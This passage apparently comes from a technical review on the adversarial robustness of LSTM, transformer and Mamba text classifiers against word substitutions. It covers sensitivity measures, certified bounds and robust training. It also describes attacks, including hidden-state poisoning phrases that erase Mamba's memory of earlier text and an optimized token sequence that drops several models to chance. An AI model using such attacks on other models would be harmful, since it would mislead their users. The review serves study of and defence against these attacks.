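The theorem also assumes that δ is independent of the other words, but a real attacker sees the text before choosing a replacement. If any vector were allowed, the attacker could align u with the vector of one important word, and the score for that word could change by the full C‖δ‖. Having to use real words limits this, but the theorem's average-case result still doesn't apply. Trained word vectors also aren't spread uniformly over a sphere, and C can be large.

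The theorem covers one attention layer. Hsieh and colleagues measured BERT and found that the change affected few words after the first layer, then spread to the whole sequence in later layers. They also compared the vectors before and after successful attacks using the ratio ‖z − z_adv‖/‖z‖, where z is the original vector and z_adv is the vector after the edit. The ratio averaged 0.83 for the BiLSTM and 0.56 for BERT. These averages give better evidence than the theorem does that the BiLSTM's states move more. But each model received different edits, and the ratio doesn't show how much of the movement was in the direction that changes the margin.

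### Average sensitivity on strings of bits

Another way to compare architectures is to make random changes to the input and count how often the output changes. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, did this with networks that classify strings of n bits. The average sensitivity of a function f is

```
S(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x′) ]
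```

where x is a random string and x′ is the same string with one randomly chosen bit flipped. Parity, which says whether the number of ones is odd or even, has a sensitivity of 1 because every flip changes it. A function that copies a single bit has a sensitivity of 1/n.

With large random weights, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs computed much more sensitive ones. About one in 30,000 of 10 million small random LSTMs computed parity on five-bit strings, but none of 10 million transformers did. With the starting weights people use in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still lower.

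Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 1,000 randomly labeled 40-bit strings until they made no errors on them, and the transformers were still less sensitive after training. When the label was instead the parity of only four of the 40 bits, the transformers learned the rule, while the LSTMs memorized the 30,000 training strings and did little better than chance on new ones. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs learned it easily and the transformers struggled.

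Theoretical work gives reasons for the transformers' preference. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights increase it greatly. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on sufficiently long inputs, randomly initialized transformers have some strings where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. This predicts that transformers cannot learn to copy the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the correct output. However, transformers did learn it at practical lengths, so the bias is weaker there than the theory for long inputs suggests.

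Low sensitivity is not always useful. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on strings with randomly flipped bits and tested whether they had learned the rule for clean strings. When the label depended on the majority value of three or five of the bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. On randomly chosen rules, transformers usually failed because they learned a simpler function that fitted the noisy data. In a related test, LSTMs also failed, but because they memorized the training strings. In a text classifier, the equivalent of the transformers' error would be ignoring a word such as "not".

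### Average sensitivity on text

The difference between the architectures did not carry over to sentiment classification. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDb, then replaced words with random ones from the vocabulary. The transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The researchers list this as a negative result for their hypothesis, along with tasks on strings of varying length, where both architectures did about equally well.

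Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, did find a difference on text. They trained an LSTM and a RoBERTa transformer (a variant of BERT) on two datasets of sentence pairs, MRPC and QQP, where the model has to decide whether both sentences mean the same. The networks had the same number of layers and the same subword tokens, and neither had any pre-training. After adding random noise to one token's embedding at a time, they counted how often the prediction changed:

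| Dataset | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| QQP | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Vasudeva and colleagues normalized each embedding, which gives its entries a variance of about 1, and then added noise with a variance of 15. The noise therefore had nearly four times the standard deviation of the original signal, so the test is more like replacing a word with gibberish than with a synonym. Noise with a variance of 4 gave similar results.

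It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They used different tasks, and although Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried noise with a variance of 15, they did not normalize the embeddings first. The same noise can disturb one network more than another if its embeddings are smaller. In any such comparison, low sensitivity is only an advantage if the classifier is also accurate, because a classifier that gives every text the same label has a sensitivity of zero.

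The LSTM was more sensitive to tokens near the end of the text, while RoBERTa's sensitivity was roughly even apart from a special token at the start. An LSTM whose memory fades would be more sensitive to late tokens if the classifier read only its last hidden state. Some of the LSTM's extra sensitivity could therefore come from reading only that state, and pooling the hidden states might reduce it.

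### Random changes and chosen changes

Average sensitivity, S(f), limits the harm from random noise. Peters and colleagues note that if each of n bits flips independently with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p × n × S(f). With 40 bits, a sensitivity of 0.01 and a flip probability of 5%, the probability that the output changes is at most 2%.

A function with low average sensitivity can still be easy to attack. For example, a function that copies one of its 40 input bits has a sensitivity of only 0.025, because flipping a random bit changes the output one time in 40, but an attacker who flips the copied bit changes the output every time.

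The Yelp experiment shows the same thing with real classifiers. The random attack in the first row of that table roughly measures average sensitivity, and its success rates were almost the same for all three models, at 1.1%, 0.8% and 1%. The greedy attack's success rates were 79%, 52% and 53%. A 100-word review has about a million possible one-word edits if the vocabulary has 10,000 words, so a 1% success rate means that an average of 10,000 edits per review change the prediction. How easily an attacker finds one depends on how those edits are distributed across reviews, which average sensitivity doesn't measure.

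Vasudeva and colleagues found that training a transformer to be less sensitive made it more accurate on blurred and noisy images. They did not test whether lower sensitivity protects a text classifier against words chosen to mislead it.

### Overwriting the state

Recurrence has one weakness that doesn't depend on average sensitivity, which is that later input can erase what the state holds. An LSTM can do this with its forget gate. Newer recurrent language models, called state space models, have a similar mechanism. In Mamba, the best-known of them, each block updates its state by

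```
h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t
```

where A_t and B_t depend on the current input. When the entries of A_t are close to zero, the block discards most of its old state.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found short phrases that make Mamba less accurate on questions about earlier text. They gave a model a scientific abstract, a phrase and six unrelated abstracts, and then asked true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means every answer was correct. Mamba scored 0.242 without a phrase and averaged 0.091 across seven phrases. Five of the seven lowered its accuracy significantly, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

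The form of the phrase affected Mamba more than its wording. In a larger set of phrases, a version of one phrase that mentioned deletion caused a drop of 7.5 points, and a harmless version still caused a drop of 5.4 points, so an instruction to forget does not explain the whole effect.

The phrases did little harm to pure transformers, although neither comparison with Mamba is ideal. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it scored only 0.033 without a phrase, so its score could barely fall. SmolLM3 scored 1.000 without a phrase and at least 0.983 with one, but it was trained to follow instructions, and no Mamba model of similar size with such training was available. Jamba, a much larger hybrid that adds attention to Mamba blocks, also kept a nearly perfect score. However, one optimized sequence containing a special token reduced Pythia, Jamba and Mamba to chance performance.

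Le Mercier and colleagues tested Mamba, not LSTMs, and the two mechanisms differ. An LSTM's gates depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so the same phrase may erase more after one text than after another. Mamba also has many blocks, and overwriting the first one wasn't enough. Most sequences optimized to overwrite it did less damage than the ordinary phrases. An LSTM classifier often has only one layer, so no other layer can preserve the information it loses.

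### Separating recurrence from other differences

If a BiLSTM is easier to mislead than BERT, the cause could be recurrence, the lack of pre-training, the way the text is split into tokens, or the readout. The comparisons control for these to different extents:

| Comparison | Pre-training | Tokens | Readout | Edits or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues, BiLSTM and BERT | BERT only | Probably different | Different | Same method, different words |
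| Hsieh and colleagues, BiLSTM and small BERT | Neither | Probably different | Different | Same method, different words |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, bits | Neither | Same | Probably different | Same |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | Neither | Same | Probably different | Same |
| Le Mercier and colleagues, Mamba and Pythia | Same data | Probably same | Same | Same |

The small BERT is the best evidence that pre-training doesn't fully explain the Yelp results. Comparing it with the full BERT doesn't show the exact effect of pre-training, because the small BERT also has fewer layers. The word vectors matter too. In Li and colleagues' tests on reviews, switching between GloVe and FastText vectors changed whether the LSTM or the self-attention network was easier to mislead.

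Tokenization matters most for misspellings. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, compared a network that combines convolution and a BiLSTM with two pretrained transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on phishing by text message. These are the relative falls in F1 at the strongest setting, in per cent:

| Model | Character changes | Spacing changes | Switching languages |
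|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution and BiLSTM | 48.7 | 72.2 | 26.8 |
| mBERT | 15.2 | 32.2 | 2.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23.3 | 35.1 | 4.8 |

Chiuseni and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, but the features they credit are subword tokens and multilingual pre-training, which an LSTM could also use. The attacks on the two kinds of model also differed, and the test set had only about 71 malicious messages.

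None of these studies compared an LSTM classifier and a transformer classifier known to share a readout. The readout matters especially for overwriting, where a later phrase erases earlier information from the hidden state. If the output layer receives only the last state, it can't use the erased information. With max or attention pooling, it can still use the states from before the phrase, much as a transformer can still attend to the earlier words. Pooling could therefore remove much of the disadvantage that recurrence causes under overwriting, though it does little against synonyms.

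## Robust training and proven bounds

The genetic attack that Jia and colleagues ran keeps 60 edited versions of a review and improves them over 40 rounds. Even if it tries eight substitutes at every step, it tests only about 20,000 versions. A typical IMDb review has 10^31 permissible versions, and one review has 10^271, so when the attack fails, an untested version may still change the prediction.

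A proven bound is a calculated range that must contain the margin of every text in A(x). If the whole range is positive, no permissible edit can change the prediction. For a convolutional network, Jia and colleagues computed such bounds for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours. Getting a range narrow enough to be useful is the hard part, especially for an LSTM.

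### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network's computation with an interval that is certain to contain it, whichever allowed words the text uses. Researchers had used it on image classifiers before Jia and colleagues extended it to LSTMs.

The calculation starts at the embeddings. For each position and each vector entry, the interval runs from the smallest to the largest value among the allowed words. Suppose the allowed words are "superb", "excellent" and "splendid", with the two-number embeddings (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.3). The intervals are then [0.4, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.6]. They form a box that contains all three words, but also points such as (0.4, 0.6) that don't correspond to any of the words or any mixture of the three.

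Three rules then carry the intervals through the LSTM. Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of an interval:

```
weighted sum a · z + b:   a · (l + u)/2 + b  ±  |a| · (u − l)/2
sigmoid or tanh:          [σ(l), σ(u)]  or  [tanh(l), tanh(u)]
product z_1 × z_2:        smallest and largest of l_1 l_2, l_1 u_2, u_1 l_2, u_1 u_2
```

The rule for sigmoid and tanh works because both functions always increase. Jia and colleagues added the rule for products, which the gates need.

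At one word, an entry of the cell state might have an old value in [1, 2], a forget gate in [0.6, 0.8], an input gate in [0.4, 0.6] and a candidate in [−0.5, 0.5].

```
forget gate × old cell state:   [0.6 × 1, 0.8 × 2]          = [0.6, 1.6]
input gate × candidate:         [0.6 × (−0.5), 0.6 × 0.5]   = [−0.3, 0.3]
new cell state:                 [0.6 − 0.3, 1.6 + 0.3]      = [0.3, 1.9]
```

If the text ends here and the output gate is in [0.5, 0.7], the hidden state is in [0.15, 0.67]. If the margin is 4h_T, as in the earlier one-unit example, then the margin is in [0.58, 2.68]. The whole interval is positive, so this prediction is certified.

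### Why long texts are hard to certify

In that single step, the width of the cell state's interval grew from 1.0 to 1.6. The old uncertainty, multiplied by the largest forget gate value, contributed 0.8 of the new width. Uncertainty about the forget gate added 0.2, and uncertainty about the new content added 0.6.

One more word with the same gate intervals gives a cell state in [−0.12, 1.82] and a margin in [−0.33, 2.66]. The lower end of the margin is now negative, so the proof fails, although there may be no edit that makes the margin that low. With more such words, the width of the cell state's interval approaches 3. With a forget gate of up to 0.99, it would approach 60, because the memory that keeps evidence over a long review also keeps the uncertainty about it. The interval for the hidden state would then cover nearly the full range the output gate allows.

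In a real LSTM, the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so when its interval widens, the gate intervals usually widen too.

Much of this width can be an artefact of the method, because IBP treats the gates and the candidate as if an attacker could set each of them separately. In fact one word sets them all. Suppose that only two words are allowed at this position, and ignore the effect of the previous hidden state on the gates:

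| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell state, if the old one is in [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | [0.8, 1.4] |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | [0.5, 1.3] |

These values produce exactly the intervals of the worked step, but the new cell state can only be between 0.5 and 1.4. The true range therefore narrowed slightly, to a width of 0.9, while the IBP interval grew by 60%. Each step's error carries into the next, so the errors compound over a long chain. Jia and colleagues give this as a likely reason why their bounds are looser for LSTMs than for other networks.

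### Certified training

A loose bound is less of a problem if training makes it tight. Jia and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of the ordinary loss L and the highest loss that the intervals allow, L_upper:

```
(1 − κ) L + κ L_upper
```

With two classes, L_upper is the loss at the lower end of the margin's interval. In the example, it is 0.44 after one word and 0.87 after two. For the LSTM, κ rose to 0.8 during training, which put most of the weight on the worst case. An epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

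Training can lower L_upper by giving synonyms similar vectors, which shrinks the boxes. To allow this, Jia and colleagues passed each pretrained word vector through a learned layer and drew the box around its outputs. When they left the layer out, or drew the box before it, a convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on held-out reviews, about the same as guessing.

Jia and colleagues also deleted from the reviews every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary that their lists of substitutes cover. Those words can't be changed under their rules, so a network could have been certified as robust by relying on them. But about half of the words in the vocabulary have no substitutes either. A network that relies on those words is robust against this set of edits, but perhaps not against an attacker with a larger list of substitutes.

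These are the results for the LSTM on 1,000 IMDb test reviews, in per cent. Worst-case accuracy must be somewhere between the two figures in each row:

| Training | Certified | After the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| With randomly edited copies | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Certified | 63.0 | 64.7 |

Adding four randomly edited copies of each review to the training data helped somewhat, but these are a tiny sample of the possible versions. With certified training, the two figures are less than two points apart, so the bounds that were useless for the ordinary LSTM are almost exact for the one trained this way.

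Jia and colleagues also examined the remaining errors, but only for a convolutional network. After certified training, the genetic attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. It succeeded mostly on reviews where the network's confidence was already low before the attack. The network had given the correct class more than 70% probability in only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

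Because this LSTM uses mean pooling, the results don't directly concern the last hidden state, but Jia and colleagues also certified a last-state LSTM on an artificial task. The network had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. This result shows that an LSTM can carry information about the first word to its final state and provably ignore the words in between. The task is close to the storage problem that Bengio and colleagues posed in 1994. However, the training sequences had at most ten words, and training worked only when the first 50 epochs used the ordinary loss alone.

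Robust training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% accuracy on its own training reviews, so it was underfitting, and making it wider or deeper did not help.

### Tighter bounds for trained LSTMs

Other methods are designed to prove more about an LSTM without retraining it, by tracking how quantities depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. A method that uses linear expressions instead of intervals gets zero.

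Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, enclosed each sigmoid and tanh between two straight lines over its range of possible inputs:

```
α_L (v + β_L)  ≤  σ(v)  ≤  α_U (v + β_U)      for l ≤ v ≤ u
```

The products inside the LSTM get linear bounds as well. The method starts at the output and works back one word at a time, replacing each nonlinear function with one of its lines. For an upper bound on a score, it uses the upper line where the weight in front of the function is positive and the lower line where it is negative. In the end the score lies below a linear function of the embeddings, which is easy to maximize. If every embedding may move by a distance of at most ε, the maximum is

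```
value at the original text  +  ε × Σ_t ‖λ_t‖
```

where λ_t holds the coefficients for word t. The method then looks for the largest ε that leaves the prediction provably unchanged. Ko and colleagues can also do this for one word at a time, and their LSTM computes its output from the last hidden state.

A certified distance ε in embedding space is hard to relate to word replacements. If the nearest synonym is further away than ε, the guarantee covers no synonym replacement. If it is closer, the proof also has to cover countless vectors that don't correspond to any word.

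*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) tightened these bounds with PROVER, which certified larger changes than POPQORN for an LSTM that reads an image of a handwritten digit in several pieces. The version of PROVER that uses fixed bounds lost precision as the network got more layers, but the version that optimizes the bounds for each input did not. POPQORN and both versions of PROVER certified smaller changes for the early pieces of the image than for the late ones. This could be because looseness in the bounds builds up from step to step or because the network is more sensitive to early input, and the bounds alone aren't enough to tell which.

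According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN obtained tighter bounds than POPQORN and was at least 19 times faster. It encloses the possible inputs in a zonotope, a shape that records which uncertainties two quantities share. The survey also covers ARC, which uses boxes and IBP instead of zonotopes to certify LSTMs against edits that a user defines as rules for transforming a string. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, write that ARC works for up to two word replacements and gets much worse with more.

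### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds harmful edits to the training data or the loss, but it doesn't prove that the model is robust. Its main difficulty is speed. Jia and colleagues ruled it out in 2019 because it required a search at every training step, but they noted that one could replace the set of allowed words with a continuous region and use gradients instead.

The simplest region is a ball around the embeddings, and Miyato and colleagues had trained text classifiers with one in 2016. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, the most harmful small change of length ε is approximately

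```
r = ε g / ‖g‖
```

One additional backward pass finds r, the shift applied to the embeddings. The network then learns to classify both the original and shifted embeddings correctly. But the ball that limits r allows equally large shifts in every direction, whether or not they lead to synonyms.

In 2021, Dong and colleagues used a better-fitting region in a method called ASCC. It searches among weighted averages of a word's embedding and those of its synonyms:

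```
x_t = Σ_w α_w E[w],    with every α_w ≥ 0  and  Σ_w α_w = 1
```

These averages form the convex hull of the words. For the three example words, the hull is a triangle with less than half the area of the IBP box, and in 300 dimensions the difference is usually far greater. The weights α_w vary continuously, so a gradient-based search can find harmful mixtures at every position at once, whereas a word-by-word search would have to test combinations.

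Bouri and Saoud compared ASCC with three other defences on a BiLSTM. SEM transforms the input so that synonyms get the same code. ATFL uses a fast gradient-based attack to generate edited texts for training. The last is certified training with IBP. Three attacks tested them on 1,000 texts per dataset: PWWS, the genetic attack, and particle swarm optimization (PSO), which takes substitutes from a dictionary that breaks meanings into small units. These are the accuracies in per cent:

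| Training | IMDb: clean | PWWS | Genetic | PSO | Yahoo: clean | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| IBP | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| SEM | 86.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 | 72.3 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| ATFL | 85.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| ASCC | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

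ASCC kept about seven to nine points more accuracy under attack than IBP on IMDb and about 15 more on Yahoo, and it lost much less clean accuracy. But its figures are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy. With IBP, most of the predictions that survive attack are probably also proven robust, as they were in Jia and colleagues' experiments.

It isn't clear how hard these tests were, because Bouri and Saoud say they limit the synonyms to a word's eight nearest neighbours but also say each attack uses its own source of substitutes. A separate comparison ran TextFooler with its default settings against BERT on 500 IMDb reviews. Accuracy under attack was only 19.4% with ASCC and 45.3% with FreeLB++, a defence from a 2021 benchmark. Robustness gained against one list of synonyms doesn't seem to carry over fully to another attack and another network.

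### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud propose a penalty that needs no list of synonyms. Write F for the computation of one LSTM cell, which takes the current embedding, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state and returns the new hidden state. A growth bound matrix M has one entry for each output i and each input j, which limits the derivative everywhere:

```
|∂F_i/∂z_j| ≤ M_ij      for every possible input z
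```

By the mean value theorem, changing the input by δ then changes output i by at most

```
|F_i(z + δ) − F_i(z)|  ≤  Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|
```

This resembles the first-order estimate of the margin's change, but it holds for changes of any size, because M limits the slope along the whole path from one input to the other. To compute M for an LSTM, Bouri and Saoud use interval arithmetic. They bound the inputs to the gates, then the gates and their slopes, and combine the results into a range for each derivative. Training minimizes

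```
(1 − β) × cross-entropy loss  +  β × Σ_ij M_ij
```

Their BiLSTM has 300-dimensional embeddings and 64 hidden units in each direction. It classifies from the final hidden states, so the robust training applies to the same readout that the basic classifier uses. M has 64 × 428 = 27,392 entries per direction. The sum of the entries was 45.3 after training with the penalty, compared with 96.5 for the ordinary network. An epoch on IMDb took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes with IBP.

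On IMDb, accuracy was 76.8% after PWWS, 77.8% after the genetic attack and 84.3% after PSO, higher than with any of the earlier defences. Clean accuracy was 89.6%, half a point higher than with ordinary training. On Yahoo, accuracy after the attacks was between 67.0% and 68.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points to 73.0%.

The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call "certified robust accuracy" is the accuracy after the PSO attack, and the experiment doesn't prove that those reviews are safe. Their use of M can't establish this either, because they compute it only for the last cell in each direction. There, M limits how much the final hidden state can change when the last word or the preceding states change by a given amount. To cover an edit made 100 steps earlier, they would also need to limit how much that edit can change the preceding states, which means chaining the bound through all the steps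 in between. Even if each step enlarged the bound by only 5%, it would be more than 120,000 times larger after 240 words.

The penalty can still make the network less sensitive to early edits, since the LSTM uses the same weights at every word. One part of M limits the effect of the old cell state on the new hidden state. For a single unit, that effect is

```
o_T × f_T × (1 − tanh²(c_T))
```

A penalty on its largest possible value pushes the forget and output gates toward lower values, so some of the robustness may come from a shorter memory. Accuracy on unedited IMDb reviews did not change, which suggests that classifying them doesn't require much more memory than the network kept. Bouri and Saoud did not measure how far back the network's memory reaches.

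Another possibility is that the attacks search badly on these networks. PWWS, for instance, has less information to guide its search if the score hardly moves. Bouri and Saoud argue that a low M makes harmful edits hard for attacks to find, but this doesn't show that few exist. They used standard attacks, and one designed around the penalty would be a better test. Such a test is most needed for the BERT result, where TextFooler lowered accuracy only from 92.1% to 90.6%.

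Bouri and Saoud also applied the penalty to a convolutional network and to S4, a state space model like Mamba but with fixed matrices in its state update. S4's derivatives are therefore the same for every input, so M can be computed exactly without interval arithmetic. The convolutional network did about as well as the BiLSTM, with 76.3% after PWWS on IMDb. S4 reached only 49.4% after PWWS and 42.6% after PSO, so an exact one-step bound evidently does not guarantee robustness over a whole review.

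### Bounding the curvature as well

First derivatives don't describe how one replacement can make another more harmful, but second derivatives do. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, therefore add a second penalty. The smooth growth bound tensor T has an entry for every output and every pair of inputs:

```
|∂²F_i/∂z_j ∂z_k| ≤ T_ijk      for every possible input z
```

The training loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the sum of M plus γ times the sum of T. With the same network sizes as before, T has about 11.7 million entries per direction. The penalty suits an LSTM because sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere. A convolutional network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so almost all its second derivatives are zero. Bouri and colleagues therefore used tanh instead of ReLU in their convolutional network.

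They prove that

```
|F_i(z + δ) − F_i(z)|  ≤  Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|  +  ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|
```

and present this as a stronger guarantee. For the same M, it is actually weaker. The first term alone is already a valid bound, as the 2025 paper proved, and the second term can only make it larger. Bounding the curvature would help if the first term used the slope at the original text instead of M. Suppose there is one input with M = 1 and T = 2, the slope at the original text is 0.1, and the change is 0.5. The 2025 bound is 0.5, the 2026 bound is 0.75, and the bound with the local slope is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30.

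Training with the new penalty may still produce a more robust network, since it penalizes weights that the first penalty doesn't. But T also covers only the last cell in each direction, so it limits how the last word interacts with the incoming state but doesn't directly limit how two earlier words interact.

The reported accuracies look much better than those from 2025, but they measure something else. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly beforehand. This is why accuracy on Yahoo appears to be 88.0% after PWWS although the network gets only 66.4% of unedited texts right. Multiplying by clean accuracy (88.4% on IMDb) gives an estimate of robust accuracy among all texts:

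| BiLSTM | Reported for the new penalty | Among all texts (calculated) | Reported for M alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 86.1 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| IMDb, genetic | 85.6 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| IMDb, PSO | 92.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Yahoo, PWWS | 88.0 | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| Yahoo, genetic | 87.5 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| Yahoo, PSO | 89.8 | 59.6 | 68.6 |

The last column repeats the 2025 figures, which appear to be shares of all sampled texts. If they are, the new penalty does slightly worse than the old one on IMDb and considerably worse on Yahoo. But if they also leave out texts the network misclassified from the start, the new penalty is ahead by 6 to 10 points throughout. In a smaller discrepancy, the BiLSTM's best result against PWWS on IMDb is 82.0% in the study of different settings but 86.1% in the main results. The advantage of adding the second penalty is unproven until someone measures both penalties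 in the same way.

### Ordinary training as part of the cause

With ordinary training, Bouri and Saoud's BiLSTM had 0.2% accuracy on IMDb under the PWWS attack. Training the same kind of network with their penalty raised this to 76.8%, and clean accuracy was also slightly higher. Even if a stronger attack removed half of that gain, an LSTM that classifies from its final states can be far more robust than ordinary training makes it.

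This makes sense if the network keeps a running total. The ordinary loss rewards correct totals on the training reviews and has no term for how much synonyms differ. Many settings of the weights fit those reviews about equally well, and nothing in ordinary training favors one that counts "superb" and "splendid" the same. Robust training does favor such a setting. With at most eight substitutes per word, a review with 10^31 versions has at least 33 replaceable words. For a perfect running total with a margin of 1.2 to survive every combination, the substitutions can lower it by at most 0.036 per word on average. The invented synonyms in the earlier example lower it by 0.5 each.

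The comparisons with convolutional networks suggest that recurrence is a problem for the proofs more than for the classifier. These are accuracies after PWWS on IMDb, in per cent, from the same experiments by Bouri and Saoud:

| Training | Convolutional network | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| SEM | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| ATFL | 63.6 | 72.2 |
| ASCC | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| Growth bound matrix | 76.3 | 76.8 |

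The BiLSTM is clearly behind only with IBP, the one method in the table that sends intervals through the whole chain of states. Jia and colleagues found the same order with certified training, where accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0% for the convolutional network and 64.7% for the LSTM. Since the BiLSTM is not clearly behind under the other defences, the results suggest that recurrence itself does not make a network hard to defend.

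Even after robust training with the growth bound penalty, PWWS still finds a successful edit for about one in seven of the IMDb reviews that the BiLSTM would otherwise get right. Some of these edits probably change what the review means, and a classifier need not withstand those. The readout could also contribute to the remaining errors. Jia and colleagues pooled the hidden states while Bouri and Saoud read the final ones, but neither group trained the same LSTM both ways.
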